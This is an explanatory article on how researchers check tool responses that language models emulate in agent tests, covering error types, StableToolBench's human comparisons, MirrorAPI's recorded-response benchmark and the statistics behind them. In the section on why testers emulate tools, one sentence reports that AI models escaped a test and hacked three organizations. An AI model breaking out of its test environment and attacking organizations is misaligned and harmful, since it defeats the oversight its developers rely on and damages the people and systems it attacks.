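# How researchers check the tool outputs that language models emulate

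## What an emulated tool output is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a shop's ordering system. The agent writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The tool runs and returns a result, which the agent reads before choosing its next call. The whole sequence of calls and results in one task is called a trajectory.

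Many tests of agents replace every tool with a second language model, called the emulator. The emulator reads a description of the tool and the agent's call, then writes what the tool might have returned. (Some papers say "simulator" or "world model" instead.) The agent gets this emulated response as the result of its call. If the response is wrong, the test may fail an agent that did everything right, or pass one that did not.

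A real tool's output depends on the call and on the tool's state, which is the data it stores and changes, such as the contents of a cart, the messages in a mailbox or the files on a disk. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, write this as a pair of functions. If *s* is the state before the call and *a* is the call, the tool's response is *o* = O(*s*, *a*) and the state afterwards is *s′* = T(*s*, *a*). The state stays the same (*s′* = *s*) unless the call adds, changes or deletes data. Liu and colleagues also allow for inputs such as the clock, since a tool that stamps records with the current time gives a different result a second later.

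An emulator usually has the code for neither function. It has the tool's documentation, which serves as the specification. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, includes the specification for a tool that lists bank transactions. It gives each argument a type and limits: a minimum amount above zero, a direction that is either "sent" or "received", and a page size from 1 to 20. It also lists the fields of a successful response (transaction number, amount, date, sender, receiver and so on) and of a failed one, which holds only a message. It contains no program code or account data.

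### What the emulator receives and returns

In one trajectory that Lee and colleagues print, the user of a food-delivery app wants the agent to clean up the cart by removing any item that costs more than $20. The app consists only of specifications, with no database or working code.

The agent logs in and calls `show_cart`. For this call the emulator's prompt contains:

- the user's request
- the name, email address and phone number of a fictitious user
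- the current date and time
- earlier calls to the same app, with their emulated responses
- the arguments of the present call
- the specification of `show_cart`

Nothing in that list specifies what is in the cart, so the emulator makes up the contents: a ribeye at $28.99, a salmon at $24.50, two burgers at $14.99 each, a salad at $11.99 and a pasta at $16.99. Two of the five entries cost more than $20, which fits a rule in the prompt that roughly 30 to 50% of the entries in a list should matter to the task and the rest should be realistic clutter.

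The agent then calls `remove_from_cart` for the ribeye and again for the salmon. Each time the emulator returns the message "Item removed." and a new total. Last, the agent calls `show_cart` again. By now the emulator is no longer free to invent. It has to work out what remains by reading back through its own earlier responses, and the sums come out right:

| Point in the trajectory | Subtotal | Fee | Tax | Total |
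|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view of the cart | 112.45 | 3.99 | 9.56 | 126.00 |
| After removing the ribeye | 83.46 | 3.99 | 7.09 | 94.54 |
| After removing the salmon | 58.96 | 3.99 | 5.01 | 67.96 |

In the middle row, the emulator returned only the total. The other figures follow from the item prices, an unchanged fee and a tax rate of 8.5%, which fits all three totals to the cent. Lee and colleagues' specification format has no field for a tax rate, so the emulator apparently generated one for the first cart and kept using it.

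Some designs give the emulator more than the history to infer the state from. The emulator in *Gecko* (2026) reads the history and a compact record of what earlier calls did. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter design with an explicit record of the state. A fact can be in this record only if it was there at the start or a call with permission to write created it. Such a record helps only to the extent that it is complete and accurate. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), emulators invented more when the scenario left facts out, and also when a weaker model kept the record. Liu and colleagues give their emulators the most information, including the full state and the tool's program code, and require them to return both a response and a list of changes to the state.

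### Why testers emulate tools

Cost is one reason researchers emulate tools. A real test environment needs working code for every tool and realistic data to fill it with, and Lee and colleagues consider the data the harder part. AppWorld, a fully programmed environment they use for evaluation, covers nine everyday apps. Lee and colleagues spent less than $6 to have a language model write specifications for 65 apps with 1,062 tools in total.

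Real tools also change over time. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested the online tools behind ToolBench, a large test of tool use from 2023, and found that only 44.4% of calls still succeeded. Most of the other calls failed because the tool was unavailable, and some failed because they lacked authorisation. When the researchers re-ran several published methods on part of the test, every method scored lower than originally reported. To address this, they had GPT-4 Turbo emulate the missing tools, using the documentation and up to five recorded real calls as a guide.

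An agent that deletes files or sends money in a live system may also do harm that nobody can reverse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists irreversible operations among the cases where running the real system is infeasible. Models can also do harm outside a test. ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) that Anthropic's models escaped a test and hacked three organizations.

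Emulation also gives the tester control. In one case, *Qwen-AgentWorld* prompts the emulator to let a software download finish and then make the unpacking fail because the disk is full. Causing the same failure at exactly that moment on a real machine takes much more work.

### How an emulated response can be wrong

Lee and colleagues' emulator emulated the cart correctly. The altered responses below are invented for illustration, and each contains one error. The accompanying cases from other work are real.

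First, an emulated output can have the wrong format. If the final cart gave the burger's price as the text "14.99", in quotation marks, where the specification calls for a number, a person would hardly notice, but an agent that writes code to add up the prices would hit an error. Liu and colleagues record a more obvious example. The real tool returned a structured object with a failure flag and the error "Security not found", but Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the emulator, returned only those three words.

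A hallucinated field is a field or value that nothing in the specification, the call or the state supports. For example, the final cart might list a garlic bread at $0.00 that nobody added. This can look plausible because shops do give such things away, and every total still adds up because the item is free. Liu and colleagues found a similar error in DeepSeek-V3.2. The call requested an analysis of one Japanese stock, Toyota. The model updated Toyota's figures correctly but then also produced a full analysis of Sony, including moving averages and a confidence score.

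Fields in the same output can also contradict each other. For example, the three remaining items might sum to $58.96 while the subtotal is given as $68.96. A reader can spot this error without knowing about the earlier calls. *When Tools Fail* (2026) deliberately introduces faults like this, such as a count of ten beside a list of two or an available product with none in stock, to see how agents recover from them. A contradiction is therefore a defect of the emulator only if the tester did not ask for one.

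Suppose the salmon reappears in the final cart, which shows four items, a subtotal of $83.46, tax of $7.09 and a total of $94.54. The figures agree with each other and match the cart the agent saw one call earlier. The response is wrong only because the agent has since removed the salmon. This is a state inconsistency, a response that contradicts the effects of earlier calls.

Reusing stored responses can cause this error. An emulator may respond differently to the same call on different attempts, which makes repeated training runs on one task unstable, so *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) stores past calls with their responses and reuses them. Lee and colleagues object that such a store returns the old response even when the agent has changed something in between. In the cart example, the two `show_cart` calls have identical arguments, so a store that matched on arguments alone would answer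 the second call with the old list containing both the ribeye and the salmon.

Another error is to report success for an invalid call. Suppose a bug makes the agent's code try to remove the ribeye twice. On the second call, the cart no longer holds that item, so the tool should return an error. An emulator that continues the pattern of its earlier responses returns "Item removed." and the bug goes unnoticed. *MCP-Persona* (2026) sorts invalid calls into those with an argument of the wrong type, a missing required field, a number out of range, or arguments that are each acceptable but contradict one another. An ordinary program can catch the first three kinds using the tool's specification, and Lee and colleagues run one before passing the call to the emulator. Such a program would not catch the second removal, because the ribeye's item number is well formed.

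Models also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a valid call. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a state in which a task was "in progress", along with a call to mark that task as completed. The model returned an error message that the task was already complete.

The last type is the omitted side effect. Removing an item should shorten the list and lower the subtotal and the tax. Suppose the final cart has the right three items and the right subtotal but keeps the old tax of $9.56. The total of $72.51 is added correctly (58.96 + 3.99 + 9.56), but the tax rate has risen from 8.5% to about 16%. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, the real tool for returning equipment also creates a log record, and five of the models they describe left that record out. Such an omission may not show in the response. DeepSeek-V3.2 returned the right text but got the state wrong, and an agent could not notice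 the error until a later call read the log.

### Four standards for a response

People who call an emulated response "good" may mean any of four things. It can be plausible, meaning it looks like something the tool could return. It can agree with the specification, with the documented fields and types and an error where the documentation requires one. It can be consistent with the state, meaning it fits everything earlier calls have established or changed. And it can match the reference response, which is the output the real tool gave to the same call.

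The altered carts show how far these come apart. The specification column below covers only the form of the response.

| Altered response | Plausible | Agrees with specification | Consistent with state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger price as text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Free garlic bread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subtotal of $68.96 | Until someone adds up the items | Yes | No |
| Salmon back in the cart | Yes | Yes | No |
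| "Item removed." for a second removal of the ribeye | Yes | Yes | No |
| Old tax of $9.56 | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who glanced at these responses would probably accept all six, and a program that compared them with the specification would reject one. A correct response can also look like a glitch, such as a cart with 400 ribeyes when the agent has just ordered 400.

There is no column for agreement with the real tool because the food-delivery app has no real counterpart. With a weather service, by contrast, an emulator might return 18 °C for Beijing when the real service would have returned 21 °C. The emulated response differs from the real one even though it is plausible, has the right format and contradicts nothing that came before. This hardly matters if the test is whether the agent can find the temperature and put it in an email, but it would matter a great deal if someone were going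 to use the forecast. Even in the email test, the emulator should return 18 °C again if the agent asks about the same city and hour.

An emulated bank balance, by contrast, can be wrong whatever the purpose of the test. Suppose an earlier response shows $500 in an account and the agent then transfers $120 out of it, with no fee. The emulator may have been free to invent the $500, but the balance after the transfer must be $380. A balance of $410 would be just as plausible and well formed, but it would be wrong. Such errors also spread, because the agent bases its next decision on the false balance. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* describes how a single made-up account or amount can persist through an entire conversation.

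*Qwen-AgentWorld* turns much the same distinction into a scoring rule. Content that the call and the history determine, such as the text of a file or the result of a computation, must match the real output exactly. Pre-existing content in the environment, such as the precise version of an installed program, need only have the right format and be plausible. Timestamps, process numbers and similar values need only have the right format and fall in a valid range. The rule is sensible, but someone still has to decide which type each piece of content is. For example, the $500 is pre-existing content when the emulator first writes it, but one call later it determines the right answer.

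Human raters can also tell plausibility from correctness, at least to a degree. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026), four people scored emulated responses in 100 conversations. The ratings averaged 4.75 for realism and 4.25 for whether the response got the outcome of the call right. The raters were told not to require a response to match the expected output, since a real tool may succeed once and return an error the next time. The second score therefore measures whether the outcome made sense, a weaker standard than agreement with the real tool.

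A real tool can deviate from its own specification, for instance when its developers rename a field and forget to update the documentation. An emulator that follows the documentation will then produce different output from the real tool. Which of the two the emulator should match, the documentation or the tool, depends on whether the tester cares about that particular tool or about tools in general.

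### Kinds of check

Researchers have four main ways to check emulated responses. Human raters score the responses, sometimes with real outputs alongside. Schema validation uses an ordinary program to compare field names, types and nesting with the specification. It is exact and takes little compute, but it misses wrong content in a valid format. A model judge is a language model that grades a response or a whole trajectory. With the earlier calls in its prompt, it can catch a response that contradicts them, if it tracks them more accurately than the emulator did. Comparison with real outputs checks the emulated response against a reference response, which researchers get from a recording or by running the tool, so this method requires a tool that works or once did.

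## StableToolBench: can people tell emulated responses from real ones?

Guo and colleagues built the benchmark StableToolBench to make up for ToolBench's broken tools, then asked people to compare its emulated responses with real ones. The emulator was GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current emulators. The benchmark is still in use. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares data formats for agents, ran agents on it with a GPT-4-based emulator as the fallback.

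### Where each response comes from

Guo and colleagues retried 16,464 ToolBench calls, and 44.4% succeeded. They sorted the failures by keywords in the error messages, so the finer categories are rough. About 30% of the unavailable tools could not be reached at all, and about 7% had changed their parameters.

Broken tools can change which agent looks best. On one group of tasks, ToolBench's developers had reported a pass rate of 57.0% for ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and 54.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both agents used a search method that backs up and tries another call after a dead end. When Guo and colleagues repeated the runs, ToolLLaMA scored 34.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 53.2%. The broken tools may not explain the whole drop, since Guo and colleagues also found randomness in ToolBench's automatic judge.

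When an agent calls a tool, StableToolBench first looks for a stored response to the same call. If it finds none, it tries the real tool. If that fails, it passes the call to the emulator.

The size of the store therefore limits how much of a test is emulated. By the final version, it held about 165,000 responses. It supplied about 97% of responses for four methods whose earlier runs had helped fill it, and between 76% and 91% for four methods built on newer models. The remaining calls went to the real tool or the emulator. Guo and colleagues were unsure whether the store would stay effective as new methods appeared.

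The emulator's prompt contains the documentation, the recorded example calls and the arguments of the current call, but nothing from the agent's earlier calls. If an agent removes an item from a cart and then requests the cart's contents, the prompt for the second call has no record of the removal.

Guo and colleagues also instructed the emulator to leave the error field empty, to write about 100 to 200 words of rich information, and to ignore any example that was empty or ineffective. They presumably did this because many of the recorded errors came from the breakage that the emulator was meant to fix. But leaving the error field empty also suppresses errors that a working tool should return, such as an error for an invalid argument. The sample call in the prompt is a health check with no arguments. A real service usually responds to a health check with a word or two, such as "ok", but an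 emulator that follows the instructions has to write a paragraph.

### The paired comparison

Guo and colleagues call their human comparison a "Turing test", after the test Alan Turing proposed, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Their version is more limited because the rater reads one fixed pair of responses and cannot make further calls to either tool.

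They sampled 70 tools that still worked and paired the real response to a call with the emulated response to the same call. Three annotators read a description of what the tool does and then compared the two responses on three questions:

- **Overall:** which one more closely resembles an actual response from the tool?
- **Format:** which one follows the documented format more accurately?
- **Relevance:** which one better fulfils the instruction, going by the documentation?

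For each question, the researchers chart the percentages of wins, losses and ties. They conclude that the annotators could not distinguish the two kinds of response very well. Ties were much more common, but when the annotators did choose, they tended to judge the emulated response more realistic, which surprised the researchers.

Guo and colleagues did not require an emulated response to match the real one. In their example, when a user asks about today's weather, the emulator need only produce a reasonable temperature. That standard does not work for a tool that converts miles to kilometres, because the arguments determine the result and a reasonable number may be wrong.

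The preference for emulated responses is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people could not tell them from real ones. Raters who see no difference should choose each about half the time. If raters choose emulated responses clearly more often, they have noticed some difference and mistaken it for a sign of the real tool. An emulator can therefore do well on this test by being recognisably unlike the real tool, as long as raters expect real tools to behave the way the emulator does.

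The many ties are also hard to interpret. A rater may declare a tie because both responses look equally real, or because the rater doesn't know how an obscure logistics service formats its output.

*SWE-Together* (2026) avoids this problem by allowing no ties. It tests emulated users of coding agents, not emulated tools, but the same design would work for tools. Four annotators saw pairs of trajectories, one with a real user and one with an emulated user, and had to pick the real one. They picked the emulated user in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Because that range includes 50%, *SWE-Together* concludes that the annotators had no statistically reliable ability to tell the two apart.

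Annotators could still have a modest ability to identify the real user, since at the bottom of the interval they would pick correctly almost 60% of the time. The interval's width matches a calculation that treats all 312 judgements as independent, although they cover only 156 pairs drawn from 52 tasks. Allowing for this repetition would probably widen the interval. Readers can work this out because the paper gives the number of judgements, the chance level and the interval.

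### Why a real response may look less real

The annotators in StableToolBench judged realism using a description of the tool, and the emulator wrote its responses from documentation of the same tool. This gives the emulator an advantage whenever the documentation is poor. Suppose the documentation for a weather tool lists a field called `temperature`, but the developers have since renamed it `t2m` and added two unexplained codes. The real response now looks broken, while the emulated one has a `temperature` field with a sensible number, so a careful rater will prefer the emulated one on format and probably overall.

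The prompt may add to this advantage, because the emulator had instructions to return substantial content every time, while real tools sometimes return an empty list, a terse error or a single word. On the relevance question in particular, a full and helpful response should beat "no results found", even if there really were no results.

The sample may also make the emulator look better than it is. Each paired comparison needed a real response, so all 70 tools still worked, whereas StableToolBench uses the emulator to replace tools that don't. Those tools may be older or less well documented, and their recorded examples may be mostly error messages. Researchers can run the same comparison on them only by using old recordings.

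### What one pair of responses leaves out

A rater with a description and two responses can judge plausibility, and can check the format as far as the description covers it. The rater usually cannot tell whether a response is correct without already knowing the fact or working it out from the arguments, as with a unit conversion. If one response gives 18 °C for Beijing and the other 21 °C, for example, the rater cannot tell which is right.

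Labelling the real response would solve part of this problem, but the comparison would no longer be a Turing test. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a model judge receives the real response, identified as real, and scores the emulated one against it on five dimensions.

A rater can't judge from a single call whether a response is consistent with earlier calls. If one call removes salmon from a cart and a later response shows it back in the cart, a rater who sees only the later response can't catch the error. StableToolBench's emulator could easily make this error because it never receives the earlier calls, and the 70 pairs could not have revealed it.

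### Fifty responses and one evaluator

Guo and colleagues also checked whether emulated responses followed the documentation. They drew 50 emulated responses at random from the paired comparison and gave them to one human evaluator along with the documentation. The evaluator judged that 45 (90%) reasonably followed it and 3 (6%) did not, and was uncertain about 2 (4%).

A sample of 50 leaves considerable uncertainty about the rate for all the emulator's responses. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it. For a sample of size *n* with an observed share *p̂*, it contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

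|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. In words, a true rate stays in the interval if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Solving for *p* gives the two ends:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p̂* = 0.9 and *n* = 50, the centre is 0.871 and the half-width 0.085, so the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 500 responses and the same share, it would run from 87% to 92%.

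The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 82% to 98% here, but it works badly for small samples with shares close to 0 or 100%. If the evaluator had accepted all 50 responses, this formula would have given an interval of 100% to 100%, even though 50 successes don't prove that the emulator never fails. The Wilson interval would have run from 93% to 100%.

The difference between 79% and 96% validity matters in a long task. If an agent makes ten calls, the emulator writes every response, and errors are independent, a validity rate of 79% per response would leave about 9% of trajectories with no faulty response. The figure would be about 35% at a rate of 90%, and about 66% at 96%. StableToolBench would do better than this because most of its responses come from the store, but many later emulated environments have no stored responses.

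Seventy pairs are too few to establish much about whether people can tell real responses from emulated ones. If 40 pairs had ended in ties and the other 30 had split evenly, the same formula would give an interval of 33% to 67% for the emulated share of wins. That would be compatible with raters who spot the real response anywhere from one third to two thirds of the time.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They don't account for the possibility that the single evaluator was lenient, that another would have interpreted "reasonably" differently, or that tools that still work are easier to emulate. Scoring decisions can shift the result. For example, counting the two uncertain cases as acceptable raises the rate to 94% and the interval to between 84% and 98%. A second evaluator scoring the same 50 responses would at least have shown how much the result depends on who does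 the scoring.

### Variety and stable scores

An emulator might also give nearly the same response to every call. To test for this, Guo and colleagues made identical calls to 246 real tools and their emulated versions. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then plotted the results in two dimensions. The real and emulated responses occupied similar regions. The researchers also made five different calls to each of 60 emulated tools, and only two tools gave exactly the same response to more than one call.

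Both checks make it unlikely that the emulator was producing stock responses, but neither tests accuracy. The clouds of points for real and emulated responses can overlap even if each emulated response is far from its own real counterpart, and two responses count as different even if they differ by only one digit.

The researchers also measured whether emulation served its main purpose, which was to keep the benchmark's scores steady. They made a growing share of the working tools unavailable and sent calls to those tools directly to the emulator. The table gives the percentage of solvable tasks that each agent passed.

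| Agent | None made unavailable | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, without search | 49.1 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4, without search | 55.4 | 55.5 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4, with search | 69.7 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with search | 73.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.2 |

The scores barely changed. Using a different version of GPT-4 Turbo for the emulator, or varying how randomly it chose its words, also made little difference. This makes StableToolBench better than ToolBench for ranking this year's agents and comparing them with last year's.

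Stable scores are weaker evidence that the emulated responses are right. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each agent had solved its task, and a judge that does not know the real temperature will accept an invented one. This judge agreed with human labels on 74% of the 50 answers that Guo and colleagues checked. The first column also includes some emulation, because the benchmark was already substituting for tools that had stopped working on their own, so the experiment only compares less emulation with more. A year later, in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), the same group compared scores in the real environment with scores under a new emulator, MirrorAPI.

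## MirrorAPI: comparing emulated responses with recorded ones

A recording of a tool's real response shows what a human rater usually can't know, such as the actual temperature in Beijing. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, from the group behind StableToolBench, recorded responses from thousands of working online tools and trained a language model, MirrorAPI, to imitate them. The group held back 600 recordings as a benchmark, MirrorAPI-Bench.

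### The recordings

The tools came from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services. A tool there can bundle several APIs that each do one job. A text-to-speech tool, for example, has an API that lists the languages the tool supports.

The researchers made trial calls to find out which APIs still worked. When language models wrote calls directly from the documentation, the calls were simple and varied little. The researchers therefore had a model first invent a situation in which someone would need the API, then write a call to suit it. They made 200 calls to each working API and stored the responses.

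The researchers then discarded most failed calls, since many came from lost connections or outdated documentation, but kept about 10,000 with faulty arguments so that the emulator could learn to return errors. They used GPT-4o to remove request-response pairs whose response did not fit the documentation. GPT-4o also wrote more pairs, guided by ten real examples each time, partly to cover APIs with few recordings. The resulting collection had 95,872 pairs from about 7,500 APIs. That total appears to include the pairs GPT-4o wrote, but the paper does not say how many there were.

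Removing responses that don't fit the documentation makes the benchmark easier than RapidAPI itself, where some tools deviate from theirs.

MirrorAPI is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For 44,440 of the training pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview wrote an explanation of how the API probably works. MirrorAPI responds directly by default, but it also learned to write such an explanation before responding.

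| Test set | Pairs | APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen APIs, successful calls | 200 | 38 |
| Unseen APIs, failed calls | 100 | 22 |
| Seen APIs with many training pairs, successful calls | 100 | 96 |
| Seen APIs with a medium number, successful calls | 100 | 97 |
| Seen APIs with few, successful calls | 100 | 81 |

"Unseen" means the API does not appear in the training data. The 100 failed calls come from only 22 APIs, so several of them may be the same error from the same API.

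### Three ways to score a response

The first measure is a rating from 1 to 10 by a model judge, GPT-4o. The judge reads the documentation, the call, the real response and the emulated one. The researchers instruct it to disregard similarity to the real response and to give 10 to anything the API could reasonably have returned. If the real response is 21 °C and the emulated one is 18 °C, the rating should still be 10. The rating measures plausibility and agreement with the documentation, so the judge can miss a faulty unit conversion unless it works out the right answer.

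BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, measures how many word sequences two texts share. Let *p*ₙ be the share of *n*-word sequences in the emulated response that also occur in the real one. Then

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *B* equals 1 unless the emulated response is shorter than the real one, in which case *B* is lower. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

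Suppose an agent needs only the balance from a bank's 100-word response, and the emulated response matches the real one except that it gives $410 instead of $380. If the balance is somewhere in the middle and no sequence repeats, the error affects 1 of 100 single words, 2 of 99 pairs, 3 of 98 triples and 4 of 97 four-word sequences. BLEU is then (0.990 × 0.980 × 0.969 × 0.959)^(1/4) × 100, or about 97 out of 100, even though the balance is wrong.

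If the real tool returns the error "Missing required parameter: city" and the emulator returns "You must supply a city", the messages share the word "city" but no sequence of two or more words, so BLEU is 0. An agent could correct its call equally well from either message. Changing the order of the fields in a record also lowers BLEU, although it would not affect a program that reads fields by name.

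The third measure, cosine similarity, depends less on wording. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two such lists *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. The two error messages about the missing city should score fairly high, but so should the two bank responses, which differ in only one figure.

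Responses about the same subject also tend to have similar embeddings, even when their details differ. On successful calls to unseen APIs, untrained Qwen2.5 averaged 53.5 out of 100, and MirrorAPI averaged 69.9. The paper doesn't compare real responses to two different calls to the same API, a baseline that would show how much of the 53.5 comes from the shared subject.

Wrong values are common enough for this weakness to matter. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as emulators, most of them general-purpose models from 2026. Of the incorrect responses, 53% contained at least one wrong value, while in 23% the only errors were missing or unsupported fields. The benchmark's grader first compares values exactly, ignoring harmless differences such as field order, and uses a model judge only when that comparison can't settle the case. Another remedy is to apply different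 rules to fixed facts and live figures, as the rubric in *Qwen-AgentWorld* does.

### The scores

The table covers unseen APIs only. Each cell gives the judge's rating, then BLEU, then cosine similarity.

| Emulator | Successful calls | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 2.99 / 7.5 / 53.5 | 1.71 / 9.2 / 36.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.93 / 13.4 / 63.1 | 2.06 / 10.7 / 36.0 |
| o1-preview, prompted | 7.67 / 19.2 / 65.6 | 1.81 / 8.4 / 37.2 |
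| MirrorAPI, direct | 6.86 / 35.6 / 69.9 | 8.28 / 89.9 / 94.1 |
| MirrorAPI, with explanation | 6.51 / 31.6 / 66.7 | 8.64 / 84.9 / 90.7 |

On successful calls, o1-preview gets the highest rating from the judge, but its BLEU score is little more than half of MirrorAPI's. Apparently o1-preview was better at writing a reasonable response, but MirrorAPI's responses were closer to what the real API would return. Much of this difference may come from the documentation, which in the paper's example gives the API's name, description and arguments but not the fields of a response. A prompted model has to make up the field names, whereas MirrorAPI was trained on names chosen by thousands of RapidAPI developers.

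On APIs in its training data, MirrorAPI has BLEU scores from 74.2 to 86.3, while GPT-4o's scores on the same APIs range from 10.0 to 14.8. Memorisation probably explains part of the gap. For example, the API that lists supported languages takes no arguments and returns the same list until its developers change it, so a model trained on that list can repeat it.

On 200 calls from StableToolBench's own store of responses, MirrorAPI had a BLEU of 27.1 and a rating of 4.76, both lower than its scores on successful calls to unseen APIs in MirrorAPI-Bench. After further training on about 110,500 other calls from the store, a version named MirrorAPI-Cache scored 84.9 and 8.82. Training on recordings evidently helps most with the tools in the recordings. The scores on unseen APIs are therefore the better guide for a tool that has disappeared and left no recordings.

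Other researchers have since adopted MirrorAPI. *ToolOmni* (2026) returns a recorded response when one matches the agent's call and uses MirrorAPI for the rest.

### Why prompted emulators do badly on failed calls

GPT-4o's rating drops from 5.93 on successful calls to 2.06 on failed ones, and o1-preview's drops from 7.67 to 1.81. MirrorAPI's rating rises to 8.28 on failed calls. With a BLEU of 89.9, it must have reproduced many of the error messages almost word for word, even though it was not trained on these APIs. Errors are easy to imitate for a model trained on enough of them. Many RapidAPI services probably use the same few messages, and some of the 22 APIs may belong to tools whose other APIs were in the training data.

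The prompt may have lowered the other models' ratings. Like StableToolBench's prompt, the one for MirrorAPI's direct mode requires the emulator to leave the error field empty and to return informative content even if the arguments are incorrect. The paper does not say whether the prompted models received the same instructions. If they did, their ratings are low partly because they followed those instructions.

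One comparison supports this account. The prompt for the explanation mode lets the model return an error when something is wrong with the input. A version of GPT-4o that reasons about the API first, and so may have received that prompt, scored 3.72 on failed calls, against 2.06 for ordinary GPT-4o. Its rating on successful calls was lower (4.45 against 5.93), so it was not a better emulator overall. MirrorAPI was trained with the instruction to leave the error field empty, but the failed calls in its training data apparently had more effect than the instruction.

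Many of the faults may also have been impossible to detect from the documentation. A language model wrote the calls from that documentation, and they were presumably meant to be valid. When such a call fails because of its arguments, it may have violated a restriction that the documentation leaves out. An emulator given the same documentation has little basis for predicting the failure.

Models do much better when they can identify the fault from the documentation. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added faults to valid calls, such as an argument of the wrong type or a missing required one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 1.71 on MirrorAPI-Bench's failed calls, detected 89.0% of these faults. On a stricter score that also required a helpful error message, it got 64.7%, compared with 98.8% for valid single calls. GTM and MirrorAPI-Bench use different judges and scales, so the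 numbers are only roughly comparable.

Even an emulator that detects a faulty argument may respond differently from the real service. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) called a search API that filters by job seniority and number of employees. The API returned 28,417 results when they wrote the employee range correctly as "51,200", but 160,884 when they wrote "51-200". It returned the same 160,884 with no range at all, so it had evidently ignored the malformed filter. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" gave no results. Every response had a success code and no error field. An emulator that rejected "51-200" would therefore be inaccurate, even though the rejection would be more helpful than the real response.

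Newer models do no worse on failed calls than on other calls when the prompt contains the information they need. In GlobeBench, which checks that the relevant facts are visible in the history, the 20 models were correct on 53.16% of the items where the right response was an error or a refusal, against 16.16% of the rest. This gap overstates how much better they are at errors, because almost all the error items are short and involve no change of state. Among items built in the same way, the gap was only 4.57 points. The models predicted an error for just 1.21% of calls that should have succeeded.

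An emulator that leaves out tool failures also gives an agent less need to recover from them. In the original StableToolBench, search with backtracking raised GPT-4's pass rate by about 14 percentage points. When MirrorAPI-Cache emulated the tools, GPT-4o's pass rate was 30.9% with search and 32.0% without it. The researchers suspect that search helped less because fewer tools failed, although the agents and the judge also differed between the two tests.

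Some later designs leave invalid calls to an ordinary program, as Lee and colleagues do. In *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the program also deliberately produces occasional rate limits and network failures, while a model fine-tuned on 241,949 request-response pairs handles valid calls. By contrast, the prompt in *Gecko* requires the emulator to invent realistic data when an agent looks up something missing from the recorded state, so a search for a customer who doesn't exist will return a made-up one.

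### Agents in real and emulated environments

The MirrorAPI researchers also tested whether agents succeed equally often with real and emulated tools. Many of the real tools needed for StableToolBench's tasks no longer worked, so the researchers had GPT-4o write new queries, each of which required two to five working APIs. They removed queries that were unsolvable or that involved a tool that failed in trial runs, which left 158.

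Three agents (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA) attempted the queries with and without search. Each used the real APIs and two emulators, GPT-4o and MirrorAPI. The researchers' chart shows that pass rates with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs for every agent, with and without search, while pass rates with GPT-4o as the emulator were considerably lower.

This is good evidence for MirrorAPI on APIs in its training data. The researchers drew the APIs from all those available, and only 49 of about 7,500 were missing from that data, so nearly every call probably went to an API in it. The comparison also has limited precision, because with 158 queries, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

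The researchers also scored each final answer for completeness, using an evaluator trained on labels from other models. Those models were instructed to assume that an answer is accurate unless it contains a severe factual error, so an agent that reports an invented temperature can pass.

The low pass rates under GPT-4o are surprising because scores barely changed in the earlier stability experiment, when Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo emulate up to half of the working tools. The MirrorAPI paper does not discuss the difference. One possible reason is that GPT-4o emulated every tool. Another is that GPT-4 Turbo had up to five recorded calls to each tool as examples, which would have shown it the field names, whereas the prompt in the MirrorAPI paper has space for only one example.

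### Why human raters could miss the difference

Annotators in the earlier human comparison often could not tell emulated responses from real ones, yet GPT-4o's responses have a BLEU of only 13.4 against the recordings. Both results can hold because the annotators knew the tool only from a description. A response with made-up field names and a made-up temperature could look as real to them as the genuine one, but both differences would lower its BLEU score. The annotators also compared responses from working tools, which probably included few failed calls, and prompted emulators do worst on failed calls.

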